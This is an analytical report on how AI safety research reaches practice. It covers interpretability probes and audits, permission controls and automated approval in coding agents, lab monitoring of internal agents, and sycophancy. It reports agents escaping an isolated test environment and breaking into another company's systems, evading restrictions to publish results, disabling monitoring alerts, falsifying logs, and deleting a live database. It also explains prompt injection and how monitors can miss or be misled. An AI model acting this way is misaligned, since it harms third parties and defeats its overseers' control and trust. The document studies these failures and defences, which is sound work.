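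*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* says that its findings informed Google's use of probes against misuse in "user-facing instances of Gemini", and elsewhere specifies that these probes target cyberattacks. A separate group at Google added them to the product in collaboration with the researchers. The main text doesn't identify the products, say which of the tested designs went into them, or explain what happens when a probe flags a request. The error rates therefore describe experiments and may not hold for the live system. The paper still documents a transfer in the narrow sense that published research informed a runtime safeguard in a live product, and many of the same people were involved in both.

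### Audits before release

Developers also use interpretability to examine models before release. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used a method that translates the model's internal states into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which starts with two copies of the model. One learns to describe an internal state in words, and the other learns to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original, so the description has to contain the information needed to rebuild it.

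In one test, Claude learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. It declined on ethical grounds, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, a method that translates Claude's internal states into text produced the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The method found signs of this unspoken recognition more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while in most of them Claude almost never mentioned it. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about real use if the model has recognised the test, and an auditor who read only the written reasoning would have missed that recognition.

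The translations may be wrong. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the describing model could produce a plausible but false description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods for this reason. They also report that AI agents equipped with the translations did better than other approaches at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Bengio and colleagues had written that methods of this kind were not known to be competitive with other evaluations. This result is evidence that they can be, although it comes from the method's inventors.

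An audit doesn't count as deployed safety infrastructure in the narrow sense, because it is not a runtime safeguard. It can contribute in the wide sense if its findings lead the developer to retrain the model or hold it back. The audit of Opus 4.6 did not stop Anthropic from releasing the model, but it may have changed how much the company trusted its other tests. That would be useful, though it would protect users only indirectly.

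### Whether the ambitious programme has paid off

Much of the field's original ambition was to take a model apart and understand every piece. Some of the strongest evidence that this hasn't worked comes from people who tried it. Neel Nanda, who helped found the field and leads DeepMind's interpretability team, now thinks the most ambitious version is "probably dead", according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, his team said it had moved from reverse-engineering models to problems where it can measure progress. The team advises researchers to try simple methods first and invent new ones only when those fail.

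Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives the example of Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognised tests, where adding a chosen direction to the model's internal state worked better than more complex methods. Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar shift, which Lindsey (2026) describes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team now favours work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read internal states and investigations of why models misbehaved.

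A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends the older approach as basic research, arguing that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be used, and that Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen how their theories would change the world. This is true of Newton and Darwin, but the same argument would equally excuse unsuccessful research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum discussion, includes a more specific complaint that if researchers must always beat simple methods on a score, only work that raises the score survives, and nobody learns how the model works.

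A better argument for patience is that the alternatives to interpretability may be becoming less effective. Auditors can now learn a good deal by reading a model's written reasoning. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If this continues, methods that read internal states will become more valuable even if they don't improve. This supports working on interpretability for later systems, but it doesn't show that a complete account of a model is possible or necessary. Marks, who is optimistic about the field, says that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

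He also describes a task that probes may be unable to do, which is telling whether a model is answering with what it believes or with what it thinks the person believes. If both give the same answer in every available example, nobody can label the examples a probe would need, and a researcher would have to identify the right mechanism inside the model. Another participant in the discussion doubts that this would happen often, since developers could put the same effort into creating better examples.

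Probes are the best evidence that interpretability research has produced something usable, but whether it deserves the credit is disputed. Researchers originally used probes to find out what information a model's states contain, which is an interpretability question. Marks would count a probe as an ordinary classifier when nobody examines the direction it has learned, and a probe can block cyberattacks without explaining anything. His definition would exclude the clearest product of interpretability, the largest subject in safety research. A more generous view credits the field with both the tool and the people who knew how to use it. Smith and colleagues began by hoping to show that autoencoders were useful, found that probes worked better, and suggested using probes for monitoring that takes little compute.

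## Permission controls in AI agents

An AI coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and downloads software, sometimes for hours on one instruction. It can do damage if it misunderstands the instruction, or if an attacker hides other instructions in something it reads, such as a web page or a bug report. In the second case, called prompt injection, the agent receives the attacker's text along with the user's request and may act on either.

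Ng and colleagues had agents in mind when they complained that researchers rely too much on training. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined the controls around agents in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They compared 59 research papers, 21 agents on the market and 26 security add-ons, as of April 2026, and concluded that no product uses the defences academics study most. Their counts don't support this conclusion, and the leading coding agents have changed a good deal since then.

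### Five kinds of control

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the login page of an online shop, and a bug report contains a hidden instruction to send the shop's password file to an outside address. Wang and colleagues sort the possible controls into five kinds:

- Scope limits fix in advance what the agent can reach. The developer lets it edit the shop's folder but cuts off its internet access, so it can't send the file anywhere.
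- Runtime approval pauses the agent and asks the user. The developer sees the upload command and refuses it.
- Written policies are rules that somebody sets down beforehand, in ordinary language or in code, such as "never open the password file".
- Trust labels record where information came from. The system marks the bug report as untrusted and blocks any upload that depends on it.
- Checks against the user's intent compare each action with the original request. Software judges that fixing a login page doesn't require uploading passwords, and blocks the upload without asking anyone.

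| Control | Papers | Agents that use it, out of 21 | Add-ons, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Runtime approval | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Written policies | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Trust labels | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks against the user's intent | 5 | 0 | 0 |

### How large the mismatch is

Thirteen papers study written policies, as many as study trust labels and intent checks combined, and 14 of the 21 agents use written policies. Wang and colleagues name trust labels and intent checks as the most heavily studied categories, but in an appendix they call written policies the most heavily represented category in academia.

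Of the 35 entries in the papers column, 22 concern controls that products use. Five papers appear under two headings, so the entries represent 30 papers, of which 19 (63%) deal with at least one control in use. The other 29 papers in the sample appear under none of the five headings. Figures from a related survey support the paper slightly better. In that survey, 15 of 41 defences relied on a language model to judge intent, and only 9 or 10 relied on explicit human participation. These figures lean towards automation, but much less than the zeros suggest.

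A narrower mismatch remains in how written policies work. Researchers mostly design precise rules that separate software applies mechanically, and none of the 13 papers presents a system designed for ordinary users to write rules in plain language. Products often rely on such rules. Claude Code users, for example, put theirs in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads along with its other instructions. Only the model's training makes it obey these rules, and a prompt injection can contradict them.

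*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in such files and estimated that built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, which it describes as an overestimate. A built-in control can block a command or a folder. It can't enforce "never commit secrets", a rule against saving passwords in a project's shared history, because it doesn't inspect file contents. The software therefore can't enforce most of the rules users write. Research has produced rules that it can enforce, but few users could write them.

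The zero for trust labels also doesn't count indirect influence. Google has added a User Alignment Critic to Chrome, a separate model that checks the actions its browsing agent proposes. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about a proposed action and vetoes the action if it doesn't fit the user's goal. Google says the design was partly inspired by CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Wang and colleagues list under trust labels. Google used an idea from the research without adopting the system, and its critic is a check against the user's intent, the other category with a zero. Chrome doesn't appear in Wang and colleagues' tables.

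### Why approval prompts stop working

All 21 agents involve people in some way, and Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that human judgement is a more reliable basis for security than any automated alternative. They also think the current arrangements work badly. A request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of approval prompts, and people who see that many stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

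Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

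The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences, so developers guarding their own code may do better. But many developers don't see the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or turned off approval prompts for shell commands. The count of 15 agents with runtime approval doesn't measure how much live use the feature covers.

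*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, describes the same behaviour among Codex users. Some switch to a mode with no restrictions. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it can write.

Permissions also tend to widen over time. Each click on "always allow" adds something the agent may do, and few products help users revoke permissions. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to permissions that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task.

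One answer is to ask users fewer and better questions. Wang and colleagues point to web browsers, whose designers made security warnings simpler and rarer after users learned to ignore them. Anthropic's data offers some support, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently read the plans, but they may reject one because they dislike the approach rather than because they noticed a danger.

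Anthropic and OpenAI chose to automate the approvals. They had a safety reason, approval fatigue, and a commercial one, since an agent that stops every few minutes can't work through a long task alone. Anthropic promotes its automated mode as a productivity gain, reporting that business users of the mode submit about 25% more code changes, though heavier users may simply be more likely to adopt it.

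### Software that approves the actions

The Decoder reported Anthropic's launch of auto mode in March 2026. Wang and colleagues' count of zero for intent checks was therefore already doubtful when they made it in April, although auto mode was then only a preview for one type of subscription. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex later in April. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, except in a configuration that handles US health data.

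Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the first version decided whether to let an action through:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead, as do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review and undo.
2. For anything else, a language model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick check blocks the action, the same model considers it again and reasons about it at length.
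4. If the action is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program asks the user.

The checking model receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attack. A separate detector scans those files and pages and warns the agent about suspicious passages.

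The second look makes the system much less annoying but somewhat less safe. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But in a set of 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions, the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true figure for the full process could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in exchange for fewer interruptions, much as the companies did with weapons filters.

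Codex starts with stricter limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the operating system confines the agent, usually to the current project, and that network access is off by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature that keeps those limits but has a second Codex agent, instead of a person, decide on requests to exceed them. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the limits. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times.

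Both companies have published error rates:

| Automated reviewer | Test | Dangerous cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, first version | 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | 83% |
| Claude Code auto mode, first version | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 94.3% |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | The 1,053 commands shown to paid testers | 89% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of overstepping | 90.3% |
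| Codex Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections aimed at running code or stealing data | 99.3% |
| Codex Auto-review | Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark | 96.1% |

The two products can't be ranked by these rates, because each company wrote or chose its own tests. The 99.3% figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and tampering with data, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses too minor to matter. Auto-review refused 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. Some of those refusals may have been right, since people approve requests so readily.

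In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode let through. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, this compares auto mode with tired reviewers. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

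Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a language model graded the sessions.

Anthropic has paid outside testers to examine both products. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the checker in response, and the checker's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including some that Anthropic had never received.

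Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts at prompt injection in a test that Anthropic paid for. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap comes from the models. Without a reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks left to stop, while Auto-review cut them by more than two-thirds. This makes the test better evidence for Auto-review than for auto mode, though OpenAI has updated Auto-review since.

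These developments undercut the claim that the industry had settled on human approval because it was more reliable. Wang and colleagues' explanation of why automation is difficult has better support. They argue that a user's request is often too vague to check an action against, and Anthropic found the same problem. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. Users know what they meant, but this helps only if they read the approval prompt.

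They also warn that an attack that works on one language model may work on the model that checks it. Withholding the attacker's text from the checker reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review offers little protection against a model that hides its aims, which could make a harmful request look innocent or cause harm inside the permitted area.

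### What other agents disclose

Claude Code and Codex are unusually well documented. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found none in 135 of 240 cases. Information was missing most often for agents that businesses use to automate office work (66%) and agents that operate a web browser (60%), and less often for chat products (44%). Claude Code was the only agent with some information of all eight kinds.

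For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Only four had a system card for the agent itself. The rest had at best documents about the underlying model, which can't show what happens once a company gives that model tools and a customer's data.

The Index checked documents and didn't test the agents, so an agent may have a working safeguard even where its entry has an empty field. Only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments when invited to correct their entries. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls disclosure "dangerously lagging", which is a fair description of the documentation but doesn't establish how safe the products are.

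Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxes for nine of the 30 agents, whereas Wang and colleagues found scope limits in 16 of 21. Scope limits are a wider category than sandboxes because they include lists of permitted tools and folders. Wang and colleagues' sample also contains many coding tools, whose users are programmers and can configure such limits.

Other kinds of agent can have quite different permission controls. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carried out tasks without stopping for approval, and the Index found no documented sandbox for it. Security researchers had shown that web pages could pass it commands. HubSpot's office agents ask for approval by default but can run without it when an event, such as a database change, triggers them. HubSpot also leaves much of the configuration to its customers, so an agent's protection depends partly on a business that may have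 no security staff.

### Who built the controls

Most of the controls in these products come from ordinary computer security. Claude Code confines its agent with Seatbelt and Bubblewrap, sandboxing tools for macOS and Linux, and other agents use the access systems of cloud providers. Chrome's critic works alongside Site Isolation, an existing barrier between websites. Phones have long used permission prompts. The critics are therefore largely right that scope limits and runtime approval did not come from AI safety research.

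It isn't clear that researchers failed by not inventing a new sandbox. Existing ones stop a forbidden upload whether the agent is confused, hijacked or pursuing an aim of its own, so researchers would have gained little from a new one. They could have done more to help the people who have to use these controls. Only five papers in the sample deal with runtime approval. One describes RTBAS, which asks the user only about risky actions. In its tests, RTBAS stopped every targeted attack and reduced usefulness by 2%, yet none of the 21 products had adopted it by April 2026. Auto mode and Auto-review also involve a person in only a few cases, but neither company credits RTBAS for the idea.

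Automated approval is much more closely connected to safety research. OpenAI described Auto-review on its alignment blog, where Trębacz and colleagues write that making such monitors hard to fool is a key goal of the company's alignment work. They also released the code, so other developers can build on it. Anthropic relied on Apollo Research to find weaknesses, and Nicholas Carlini, who contributed to Anthropic's August article, also co-wrote the CaMeL paper. These are transfers in the narrow sense, and as with the weapons classifiers, the work was done mostly inside the companies that owned the products.

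The study by Wang and colleagues can't settle how well the AI safety research community does overall, because it included papers regardless of their authors' aims. The papers came from conferences on security, operating systems, software engineering, machine learning and language processing, and many of their authors would probably call themselves security researchers. The study's two zeros therefore reflect academic computer security as much as AI safety.

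OpenAI's sample gives a rough idea of how the work divides between the two traditions. The sandbox, an old idea, handled about 93% of the agent's actions without involving the reviewer. The remaining 7% were requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits, where a mistake could affect other people's systems.

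## Monitoring of AI agents inside the laboratories

AI companies use their own agents to write code and do research, and they run many more while training and testing new models. Some of these models are more capable than any model on sale, and they often run without the safeguards used in products. A company can monitor these agents without asking permission or inconveniencing customers. Although this monitoring isn't a product safeguard, it is therefore a good test of whether developers apply published safety ideas when they face few obstacles. OpenAI had such monitors by late 2025, but in July 2026 they weren't running on a group of agents that broke into another company's systems.

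### What a monitor reads

A monitor is a second system, usually another language model, that reads a record of the commands an agent ran, the files it changed and the messages it sent. If the record looks suspicious, the monitor alerts a person or stops the agent. Some monitors also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act.

An agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete one of the tests. The record of its actions would show a deleted file, which could be ordinary tidying. If the agent had just written "without this test everything will pass" in its reasoning, the monitor would have much better evidence of cheating. But a model may not write down everything that influences it. Developers could also make the problem worse by penalizing suspicious reasoning during training, because the model might learn to leave out such sentences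 and cheat anyway.

A monitor that checks each action in advance, as Auto-review does in OpenAI's Codex, can prevent harm but may miss a series of actions that together lead to harm. A review of the whole session afterwards can detect such a series, though perhaps too late to prevent the harm.

### From research to internal use

PulseAugur's *OpenAI uses LLMs to detect and flag AI misbehavior in reasoning models* summarises research that OpenAI published in 2025 and that underlies its monitors. One language model read another's chain of thought and detected when the second model was exploiting loopholes in programming tasks. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* described joint work with Apollo Research on models that withhold or distort relevant information. Training o3 to reason about written rules against scheming cut this behaviour from 13% to 0.4%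 in tests. OpenAI cautioned that the results relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning, and that the models might have recognised that they were being tested.

OpenAI began monitoring its internal coding agents at about the same time. By March 2026, when OpenAI described the system, it had been running for five months and had covered tens of millions of sessions. IT Brief UK reports that no real session triggered the most serious kind of alert and about 1,000 triggered a moderate one, many of them deliberate tests by staff. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate each one. Blockchain News reports that the monitor reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their end and covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic.

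OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but the comparison would not reveal misbehaviour that both employees and the monitor missed.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a new model that could work alone for very long periods and soon caused problems that tests before internal use had not predicted. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. It spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and published the results on a public website, because it was following the instructions of the benchmark it was working on. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own entries, which an alert after the event could not have undone.

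OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. The company judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including an agent's attempt to get into other employees' computers without a good reason.

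An OpenAI employee who writes as roon saw it as a good sign that the company had taken down a popular system even though this slowed it down. Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed, and warned in his newsletter, thezvi, that a company that keeps patching one problem at a time is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI had published its account on July 20, the same day it linked a much more serious incident to agents in its own testing environment.

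### The safeguards missing in July 2026

From July 8, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking ability got out of their isolated environment, and between July 11 and 13 hundreds of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it describe which safeguards were in place:

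| Safeguard | State during the test | Reason or cause |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking | Switched off | OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability |
| Auto-review and the instructions and software used in products | Not applied | OpenAI tested research models with a simpler setup |
| Monitors that read the chain of thought | Not running | OpenAI had concentrated them on internal coding agents |
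| Isolation from the internet and from other agents | In place, but the agents got around it | Supporting software had flaws unknown to OpenAI |
| Ordinary security alerts | Working | Staff did not grasp what the early alerts meant |

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, since a filter that blocks hacking makes it impossible to measure how well a model can hack. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only alerts people, because it doesn't restrict what the agent can do. A monitor would also have improved the measurement, because the agents were trying to cheat on the test and their scores could have reflected cheating instead of hacking skill.

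The evidence that the missing product safeguards mattered is weaker than the evidence that the missing monitors did. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, adding its products' usual instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary. They also measure only how often a model misbehaves, and even rare misbehaviour is likely to happen somewhere when tens of thousands of agents are running, as they were in July.

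In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had given customers this safeguard but hadn't applied it to its own riskier work. The company says it relied on isolation to make such tests safe, and it had checked the sandbox beforehand. Isolation was a reasonable first defence, but OpenAI had no second one that could detect what the agents were trying to do.

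### The alerts that came before

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through a channel it wasn't supposed to use, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped.

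After another alert on July 5, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on July 7. The leaders handling the response did not yet know that agents had been communicating in this way, or understand why it mattered. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the tools in use at the time had already alerted the team on June 27, and the test continued. The August system might have given a clearer warning, since it reads what agents say they are trying to do, but somebody would still have needed the authority and the instructions to stop the test.

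Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' work for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers estimated that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and 700 had joined the attack.

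The team did not examine the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies, and it did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI is therefore the only source for why the safeguards were missing. Its explanation is fairly credible because it is unflattering, but its claims about how well the missing safeguards would have worked are more convenient for the company.

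METR and OpenAI also give different impressions of how far a monitor could have trusted the agents' records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both can be true if the monitors use a separate log, but METR did not test that.

### Training pauses and new rules

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. According to thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and the new monitors.

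OpenAI also began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for training and evaluations that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. For models in the class of its next flagship, Astra, the requirement also covers all other work with tools. In the longer term, OpenAI aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools.

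OpenAI also changed how it responds to alerts. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This addresses the decision of June 27 by making uncertainty a reason to stop. OpenAI was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

Anthropic had a similar gap. It said in July that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during tests run without the monitoring and classifiers that it uses on public versions. In an August post, it reported that it had halted evaluations, paused some training environments and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is a large share of staff for a company of its size, but it doesn't show how much of Claude's internal work a monitor now reads, and some of the privacy and reliability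 work may not involve agents.

In September, OpenAI said that safety cases should precede major training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Industries such as nuclear power and rail use them. Developers normally go ahead unless they find evidence of danger, whereas a safety case requires them to have evidence of safety first.

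In the same month, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The new monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then again paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

### What OpenAI monitored by the end of the year

On October 29, OpenAI published a description of its expanded system. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describe four stages, which use more computing as they go on:

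1. An activation probe looks for worrying patterns in the model's internal state. It passes on whatever it flags, plus a random 5% of everything else.
2. A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent examines suspicious cases. It can read the agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's record with network logs and other data before deciding whether to alert a person.

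The first stage uses the same kind of probe as the weapons filters, so interpretability research has also reached internal monitoring. OpenAI is still studying whether the probes can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it adds the random sample. If a probe misses one instance of misbehaviour, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If the probe misses 20 instances, and OpenAI samples each one independently, the chance of including at least one is 64%. The sample is therefore more useful for discovering a kind of misbehaviour that the probe repeatedly misses than for catching a single rare incident.

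OpenAI's most advanced training runs and internal Codex sessions skip the probe and go to the second stage. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI was moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between checks, which suggests that an agent could previously work for longer without one.

Coverage depends on how capable the model is. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it monitors every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every other setting that involves tools. It says it monitors most workloads for models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, as well as all internal Codex traffic. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* shortens this to all frontier training runs and evaluations, which overstates the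 coverage. The main model in the July intrusion was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI might monitor most, but not all, of a similar model's workloads.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 18 the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, and most other internal and external settings. The company had also introduced safety cases, stopped giving models live internet access during its most advanced training, and held back a model from release. It gave no percentage for "most", so outsiders can't tell whether 1% or 40% of activity remained unmonitored.

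The evidence that the monitors work is also limited. OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new system running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors, so the replay partly tested them on behaviour it had tuned them to catch. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. The September detection is more convincing because it happened during real work, though it is one case, and the alert came after the model had reached the internet.

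A week before OpenAI published the description, it disclosed that its agents had weakened and switched off alerts for an internal monitoring system while working on two coding tasks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that the company had no "satisfying explanation" and was investigating whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. A coverage figure is meaningful only if the monitor stays on, and agents with permission to edit the monitoring code can switch it off. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's tests of the expanded system included attempts by agents to evade or disable it.

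### Too little research or too little use of it

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, think the companies have often failed to use safeguards they already have. Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports on a briefing they gave in Washington on September 29. Chan said that models inside the laboratories haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this may have contributed to some of the recent incidents but did not say which.

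The companies' statements support Chan on the main incidents. OpenAI had said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic had said much the same about its three cases. These admissions cover only particular tests, though, and Chan gave no figures for how often laboratories run models without safeguards. His description also fits OpenAI better in July than in late September, by which time the company had extended its monitors to much of its research. He and Manning had just published a paper with senior figures from both companies, so they are better informed than most critics and have less reason to be hostile.

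The July intrusion was mainly a failure to apply existing research. OpenAI had published the idea of monitoring a model by reading its reasoning, built a monitor that did this, and run it on its coding agents for months. More papers on monitoring would not have helped while the company was not using that monitor on its evaluations. Extending it to them took computing power and engineering work but, as far as OpenAI's account shows, no new discovery. OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for many evaluations within about five weeks of identifying its role in the attack.

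Some of the failures had little to do with AI safety research. Staff saw the warnings but lacked clear rules about when to stop a test, and the isolation failed because of flaws in ordinary software. Hospitals and power stations have long had procedures for stopping work when an alarm may be false. Business Standard reports that a paper Anthropic published in November recommends restricted environments and real-time monitoring for risky evaluations, measures most security engineers would have recommended years earlier.

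The research also has gaps. Nobody at OpenAI could explain why its agents had disabled alerts, and the company doesn't yet know whether its probes detect new kinds of misbehaviour. METR's team had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records of the July incident, and found the agents often unreliable. Chan called such tools "super, super unreliable". Companies depend on similar tools to monitor millions of sessions, and those tools may get less information as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Applying today's monitors everywhere would have caught much of what went wrong in July, but companies would still not know how to monitor a model whose written reasoning no longer reveals what it is doing.

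## Safeguards for distressed and young chatbot users

A chatbot can harm people who aren't trying to misuse it, such as by agreeing with a delusion or encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts. Protections against this kind of harm came later than the research on it. Researchers had measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, by 2023. OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests only after withdrawing a ChatGPT update in April 2025. It added many of its protections for distressed and young users after families began to sue.

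### What researchers knew in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Sharma and Tong later worked on Anthropic's weapons classifiers as well. The team ran four tests:

- They asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution. The comments were more favourable when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it.
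- They challenged answers by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure of it. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%.
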